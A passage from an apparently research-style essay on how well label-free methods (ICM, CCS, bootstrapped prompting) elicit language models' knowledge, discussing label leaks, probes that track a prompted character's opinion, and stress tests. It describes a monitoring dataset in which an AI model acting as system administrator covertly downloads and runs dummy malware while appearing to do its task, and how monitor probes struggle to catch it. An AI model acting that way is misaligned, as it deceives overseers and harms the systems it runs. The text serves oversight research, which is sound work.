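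Combining the teacher's label with the strong model's judgment can fail to correct the teacher's mistakes when the strong model is unsure. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time and wrongly prefers reply A. If the strong model gives B a 90% chance of being better, the odds for A are 7/3 × 1/9, or about 0.26, and the label changes to B with a probability of 79%. If the strong model gives B only 52%, the odds for A are 7/3 × 48/52, or about 2.2, and the label stays at A with a probability of 68%. In that case, the teacher's mistake enters the training data almost unchanged.

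Wen, Qiu and colleagues think the base model's preferences between A and B were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They suspect the problem was how they elicited the model's opinion rather than a fundamental flaw in the method, because they only had the model choose A or B in a single word. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and datasets on which the agents found them. Both explanations could be true, and a single trial of one method cannot separate them.

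### Keeping labels out of the choices

The simplest protection is to fix the prompt, the layer, the length of training and all other settings before looking at a test score. Experimenters can tune these settings on other tasks that have labels. This is realistic because a developer with one task that nobody can label will usually have many that people can label. Burns and colleagues (2023) tuned their methods on 8 of their 22 language datasets and only on their smaller models, and kept GPT-4 and most of the other datasets for later.

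Some choices depend on the task, and the method has to make them without labels. It can use criteria such as the training loss of CCS, agreement with a weak teacher, or the speed of the search, which Wen and colleagues used to set the weight on predictability in ICM. These criteria sometimes choose badly, and those bad choices count as part of the method's performance. An experimenter can still report the score with the best possible choice, as long as it appears alongside the main result and doesn't replace it. The difference between the two scores shows how much a better criterion could improve the score. Burns and colleagues (2023) found a difference of 10 points of PGR for the choice of when to stop training.

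The golden-label run may use labels for all of these decisions, since its purpose is to show what the model can do with them. But these labels should come from a separate validation set, or the ceiling will be too high for the same reason.

Shuffling the golden labels is an easy way to find label leaks in the code. The experimenter shuffles them before any step that balances the classes or groups the answers, then reruns the method on the same items with the same random seed. If the method really uses no labels, its output will not change. On TruthfulQA, the groups of answers would change, which would reveal the leak.

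Wen, Qiu and colleagues recommend entirely held-out datasets for the final test. Once someone uses the result on such a dataset to improve the method, the dataset becomes a validation set. Researchers have already compared many variants of label-free methods on the mathematics, TruthfulQA and Alpaca tasks, so these are now validation sets. A small gap on them is therefore weaker evidence for a new method than it was for ICM.

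Experimenters should report the score of the final checkpoint, or of a checkpoint chosen by a label-free rule fixed in advance, because a user without labels would end up with that model. For the attempt to reproduce ICM's labels on Alpaca, this means reporting 46% instead of 75%.

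## Whether equal accuracy carries over to tasks without labels

Even if no labels leak and a method scores exactly as high as the golden-label model, the two models have only made the same number of mistakes on the test. They may have made different ones. If two classifiers each judge 90% of True-or-False items correctly, the share of items on which they disagree is

disagreement = error of A + error of B − 2 × (share that both get wrong)

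If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, they disagree on none of the questions if they make identical mistakes, 18% if their mistakes are independent, and 20% if they never make the same one. On the mathematics task, the model trained with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) scored 77.0% and the golden-label model scored 78.1%. With those scores, they could disagree on anywhere from about 33 to more than 1,300 of the 2,971 test solutions.

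Two models with equal accuracy on one task can score differently on another task with a different mix of questions. Suppose that a popular misconception suggests the wrong answer on a tenth of the test questions. Model A gets 10% of every kind of question wrong. Model B gets all the misconception questions wrong and everything else right. Both score 90%. On a new task where misconceptions affect half of the questions, A still scores 90%, but B scores 50%.

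### Errors that match the model's own beliefs

Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with golden labels that had been randomly corrupted to the same accuracy, and ICM's labels worked better for training Llama. This is some evidence that ICM's mistakes differ from random ones, and that the results of training Llama depend on more than the accuracy of the labels.

Suppose a model wrongly judges it true that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. If ICM labels that claim True, the label is consistent with the model's other judgments, and the model would have got the claim wrong anyway. A random error might instead label "Paris is the capital of France" False. That label makes it less clear what True and False mean in the prompt, and can lower accuracy on questions the model normally answers correctly.

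The errors that do less harm in this experiment could do more on a task without labels, because they are harder to find. A model would give the label on the Paris claim a low probability, so someone could find it by looking for improbable labels. The label on the Great Wall claim would pass that check because the model gives it a high probability, and it would also pass a check for contradictions with the other labels. On a task that nobody can label, these may be the only checks available.

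The experiment used prompts rather than fine-tuning and compared only overall accuracy. It did not check whether ICM's mistakes clustered in certain kinds of question, which would show whether the ICM-trained model is more like A or B.

### A character's opinion in place of the truth

A label-free method could also get high accuracy on a benchmark by tracking something that happens to coincide with the truth on that benchmark. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), for example, looks for a probe that assigns confident, opposite probabilities to a statement and its negation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can meet this condition without tracking the truth.

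Their proof takes only a few lines. Choose any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now take a probe with p⁺ = h for the "Yes" version of each question and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" version. The quantity that CCS minimises is then

(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

Zero is the lowest possible CCS loss, so a probe that counts words does as well on CCS as a perfect truth detector. A related theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Given any probe and any chosen set of answers, we can replace both probabilities with one minus their value wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one. The new probe gives the chosen answers and has the same loss, provided the loss treats high and low probabilities symmetrically.

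The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. A linear probe may not be able to express the word-counting rule. Which feature CCS learns depends on the prompt, the model and the training algorithm, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that none of these gives a principled reason to expect that feature to be truth. In practice, they expect CCS to find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

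They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. In the modified version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review. They chose that opinion at random, so it contained no information about the review. For each method, they trained 50 probes from different random starting points.

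The probes classified the reviews well when the prompt didn't include Alice's opinion. When her opinion was added, they predicted it with high accuracy and classified the reviews poorly. Two simpler unsupervised methods did the same, so the problem is not specific to the CCS formula. The supervised probe used as the ceiling worked well in all of the experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews, and the label-free methods had detected Alice's opinion instead.

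Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, once for Alice and once as the proposed answer, rather than representing Alice's opinion as such. Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way because the prompt did not state Alice's answer for the text in question. In that experiment, Alice classified texts by topic and always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given for companies, while performing well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly kept giving the correct answer.

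#### How many features look like truth

Collin Burns, the lead author of the CCS paper, proposed in 2022 that if only a few features behave like truth, a researcher could list them all and work out which one is the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent, so adding more consistency rules would not exclude them.

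Wen and colleagues say that ICM addresses the problem through mutual predictability, the requirement that the model can predict each label from the others. That should exclude arbitrary features such as word counts, which a language model would not readily infer from examples. But it may not exclude Alice's opinion. If her opinion appeared in every prompt and every label agreed with it, each label would be very easy to predict from the rest. ICM would then find the true labels only if the model could predict them even more easily.

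### Three stress tests

Alice is an artificial distraction, and most of those experiments were about CCS and similar probes. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on data meant to resemble real uses more closely. They argue that standard benchmarks are too easy because nothing in the data is more salient than the truth, about half of the training examples are correct, and every example has a definite answer. They built datasets to remove each of these advantages.

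Every method gives each claim a truth score. For prompts, the score is the log-probability of the positive answer, such as "True", minus that of the negative answer. For probes, it is the difference between the claim's "Yes" and "No" activations along the probe's direction.

| Method | Labels used | What produces the score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | None | The claim alone |
| Random few-shot | None | Examples with random labels |
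| Bootstrapped few-shot | None | Examples that the model labelled in earlier rounds |
| Random probe | None | A random direction |
| CCS | None | A direction that gives "Yes" and "No" versions opposite, confident scores |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | None | The direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" versions vary most |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Number comparisons | A direction learned from claims about which number is larger |
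| CCS combined with easy-to-hard | Number comparisons | A direction that does well on both objectives |
| Ensembles | None, or number comparisons | A weighted sum of many random probes or PCA directions |
| Golden few-shot (ceiling) | Golden | Correctly labelled examples |
| Supervised probe (ceiling) | Golden | A direction learned from correct labels |

The ceilings also learned from their labels which claims had no answer, while the other methods had no indication that such claims existed.

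#### Features more salient than the truth

In one set of tests, Llama 3.1 8B was given a correct and an incorrect solution to each school math problem from GSM8K and had to judge which was more correct. The sycophancy test added "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is" to the prompt, followed by the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation, and most lost less than 2 when one solution was rewritten in the past or future tense.

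A 10-point drop in overall accuracy can include a much larger drop on the questions where someone would most need an independent judgement, which are those the professor gets wrong. Suppose a method is right 80% of the time without the professor, and then copies the professor on a third of the questions. Since the professor is right half of the time, overall accuracy falls to 70%. But the method is right on 87% of the questions where the professor is right and on only 53% of those where the professor is wrong, which is hardly better than guessing.

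Canavan and colleagues also used datasets that already contained a competing feature. LIAR contains political statements, each labeled for whether it is factually correct and whether it leans left or right. The two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked for political leaning, every method's predictions matched the political labels better than the factual ones, as they should. When the prompt asked for factual correctness, the predictions still matched the political labels better for every method except the ensembles of PCA directions.

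An 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information needed to classify many of these statements correctly, which would lower factual accuracy whatever the method. But missing information alone would produce guesses unrelated to politics, so the match with political leaning is evidence that the methods found the wrong feature.

Results were similar for Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. When the question in the prompt was whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. Changing the question was therefore often not enough to change what the method measured.

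#### Training sets that are mostly one class

People might want label-free methods for finding rare events, such as malicious code in a large amount of harmless code. Accuracy is a poor measure there, because calling everything safe would be 99% accurate if 1% of the code were malicious. Canavan and colleagues therefore use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores get about 0.5.

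For example, suppose three correct solutions get truth scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two wrong ones get 0.5 and 0.2. The correct solution scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong solution, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC does not depend on the cutoff between True and False, or on how common each class is.

There was good reason to expect CCS and PCA to fail on one-sided training sets, because both first subtract the average "Yes" and "No" activations. If every solution in the training set is wrong, every "Yes" version is false and every "No" version is true, so subtracting the averages should also remove the difference between true and false.

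On mathematics, CCS and PCA did at least as well when the training set contained only wrong solutions as when it was balanced. They did significantly worse with only correct solutions, as expected. Canavan and colleagues call the first result surprising and do not explain it. Perhaps wrong solutions differ more in how wrong they look to the model, so some variation between true and false remains after the subtraction, but the experiment did not test this.

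The computer commands were harder to classify. Each item in that dataset, Ctrl-Z, is a sequence of ten commands from an AI model acting as a system administrator. In the malicious sequences, the model downloads and runs dummy malware while appearing to work on its assigned task. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe did well, with an AUROC of 0.87 for Llama 70B. With Llama 8B, the probe's AUROC stayed below the 0.75 that CCS had reached on a balanced training set.

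Performance was already low with balanced training data because of salient features such as length, according to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a blog post on the same experiments. The data may also contain an unintended clue that makes the task easier. A weaker model had written at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a method could have ranked some sequences correctly by recognising the weaker model's style.

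Even 0.87 might not be good enough for monitoring. Suppose the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width, and 100 out of 10,000 sequences are malicious. A threshold that catches 80 of the malicious sequences would also flag about 2,200 safe ones, so someone would have to inspect about 28 safe sequences for every malicious one found.

#### Claims without a right answer

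The remaining test is the mixture of mathematics solutions and political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. To check whether opinions got intermediate scores, Canavan and colleagues used Llama 70B and measured the AUROC on the mathematics items together with what they call relative confidence:

relative confidence = ½·V_m / [½·V_m + ½·V_o + ¼·(μ_m − μ_o)²]

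Here V_m and V_o are the variances of the scores for mathematics and opinions, and μ_m and μ_o are their averages. If correct solutions score +1, wrong ones −1 and all opinions 0, relative confidence is 1. If half of the opinions score +1 and the other half −1, it is 0.5. If every opinion scores 2, relative confidence is 0.33, because the method has separated politics from mathematics instead of showing uncertainty.

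Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, but relative confidence was below 60% for every method without golden labels. If the average score is the same for mathematics and opinions, a relative confidence of 60% means that the scores for opinions are spread about four fifths as widely as those for mathematics. A user could not tell from such scores which claims had an answer.

The methods failed in different ways. CCS largely learned to separate the two datasets. Bootstrapped prompting did well on mathematics, but Canavan and colleagues report in the blog post that it ended up marking all the politically liberal answers correct. Each round of bootstrapping reuses the model's earlier answers, so a slight initial preference can become a consistent one. Accuracy on the mathematics items would not have revealed this political preference.

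#### Partial help from ensembles and easy labels

The ensembles are built in the hope that one of many directions found without labels corresponds to the truth. The label-free version adds probes one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the current ensemble on at least half of the examples. This stops probes from cancelling one another out but gives no special weight to truth, so if most of the probes track political leaning, the ensemble will too.

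Another version chooses the weights using labelled number comparisons, such as "seven is larger than three". A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on these comparisons gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. This resembles Burns's idea of listing the truth-like features and picking the right one, except that the choice is based on easy questions with known answers. It can work if the probe that detects truth in the hard data also classifies the number comparisons correctly.

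These additions sometimes helped. Ensembles of PCA directions avoided the political feature on LIAR but not toxicity on Civil Comments. Easy labels helped with malicious commands, but only for the larger model. No method did well on all three challenges, and without labels on the real task, a user would not know which method to trust.

#### What the tests leave open

Canavan and colleagues list several limits. They did not test fine-tuning, weak-to-strong methods, or an AI system that deliberately interferes with attempts to elicit its knowledge. Mixing school mathematics with political opinions is also unrealistic enough that some methods could tell the two datasets apart. Simple remedies might help, such as balancing the training set with rough labels from zero-shot prompting, although those labels could suffer from the other two problems.

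Canavan and colleagues did not test ICM itself, which is the most important omission for the comparison with golden labels. They used bootstrapped prompting instead because earlier work had found that it produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. But two methods with similar accuracy on ordinary benchmarks could still be affected differently by a professor's opinion. The claim that fine-tuning on ICM's labels matches fine-tuning on golden ones has therefore not been tested under these conditions.

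### How benchmark tasks differ from superhuman ones

The stress tests use questions that people can answer. Questions that only a superhuman model could answer may differ in further ways. Burns and colleagues (2023) describe two such differences for their own weak-to-strong experiments, and both could make current results too optimistic.

Equal accuracy on these benchmarks may not carry over to tasks without labels, because the model may have acquired the relevant knowledge differently. People discuss the topics of these benchmarks online, so a model has probably read about most of them in pretraining. This is very likely for SciQ, the set of science questions, even if the exact questions were not in the training text. A superhuman skill might never appear in human writing. A model might acquire it through reinforcement learning, for instance, and such a skill could be harder to elicit than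 something the model has read many times. Burns and colleagues suspect that this difference inflates the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning, because prompting should work best on tasks that resemble familiar text.

Their experiment with AlexNet partly answers this question. The student models beat their supervisor although they had seen no labels in pretraining, so elicitation can work for knowledge that a model has never seen stated. But recognising objects in photographs is easy for people, and the larger student recovered less than half of the gap to its ceiling.

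The other difference is how easily a model can imitate its supervisor's mistakes. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes, but not what a smaller language model would get wrong. Burns and colleagues (2023) found that larger students agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller students did, even though training pushed them to copy those errors. In early experiments with different types of error, students also generalised better when the errors were harder to imitate.

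With human supervisors, the trend could reverse. A more capable model would be better at predicting what a person would say, and training on human labels might teach it to do just that. Weak-to-strong results would then look better with a small model as supervisor than with people.

Unsupervised elicitation has no supervisor to imitate, but it only partly avoids this problem. The model has still learned what people tend to believe and can predict those beliefs well. On a question that most people get wrong, a search for predictable labels could therefore choose the popular answer.

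### The case for relying on benchmarks

A defender of the benchmark results could reply that golden labels are the wrong comparison for such tasks, because nobody will have them. The realistic alternative is human labels, which get worse as tasks get harder. If golden labels would give 90%, a label-free method 80% and human labels 65%, the label-free method is the right choice despite the 10-point gap. Wen and colleagues expect unsupervised methods to beat human supervision for future models with broad superhuman abilities. In their author-gender task, a small example of this, human labels were barely better than chance and ICM came close to golden labels.

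The stress tests can also be criticized. It is reasonable for a model to give weight to a professor's answer, because real professors are usually right about school mathematics. The experimenters made this one right half of the time and did not tell the model. In practice, someone could delete such remarks from the data before using the method. The results on mathematics with only wrong solutions also show that a plausible argument for failure can be mistaken.

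These are good reasons to prefer a label-free method when the other options are bad, but they do not show how accurate it would be. In the example with accuracies of 90, 80 and 65%, a user without labels could not tell whether the method was 80% or 50% accurate. Deleting distracting remarks works only for distractions that people notice, and nobody can delete the political leaning of a political statement. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method that looks for AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss. If it failed, people might not notice until something went badly wrong.

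Wen and colleagues say that when a model labels data according to a written principle, people still need to check that it interprets the principle as intended.

### Tests that would support transfer

Experimenters could start by publishing each model's answer to every test item. Readers could then see how often the method and the golden-label model disagree, and whether the method's mistakes cluster in certain kinds of question. In tests with a distracting feature, experimenters could also report accuracy separately for items where the feature points to the right answer and items where it points to the wrong one. Matching golden labels in both groups would be much better evidence than matching them on average.

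Researchers should also run ICM with fine-tuning on the stress tests and compare it with a ceiling model fine-tuned on golden labels for the same examples. If the gap stayed small with a professor in the prompt and with few correct examples in the training set, it would be more reasonable to expect a small gap elsewhere.

Experimenters could avoid answers that appeared in the pretraining data by asking questions that had no known answer when pretraining ended, such as how an experiment still in progress will turn out. They would run the method, save its answers and score them when the results came in, so nobody could tune the method on the labels. The model's knowledge would have to be useful for these questions, or the ceiling would be no higher than chance.

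To study errors that models can easily imitate, Burns and colleagues (2023) suggest checking whether their results hold when third-grade pupils supervise the strongest models. Experimenters could also use the pupils' answers to test unsupervised methods, by taking questions on which the pupils share a misconception and counting how often a method gives their answer instead of the correct one.

Even without labels, a user can check an unsupervised probe on the real task by running it with two prompts and comparing the answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that the accuracy of unsupervised probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, changed when the prompt told Chinchilla to interpret questions literally. Without labels, there is no principled way to choose between the prompts with and without this instruction. But whenever their answers to a True-or-False item differ,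 one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 20% of items, their average error is at least 10%. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because both prompts could lead the model to the same popular mistake.
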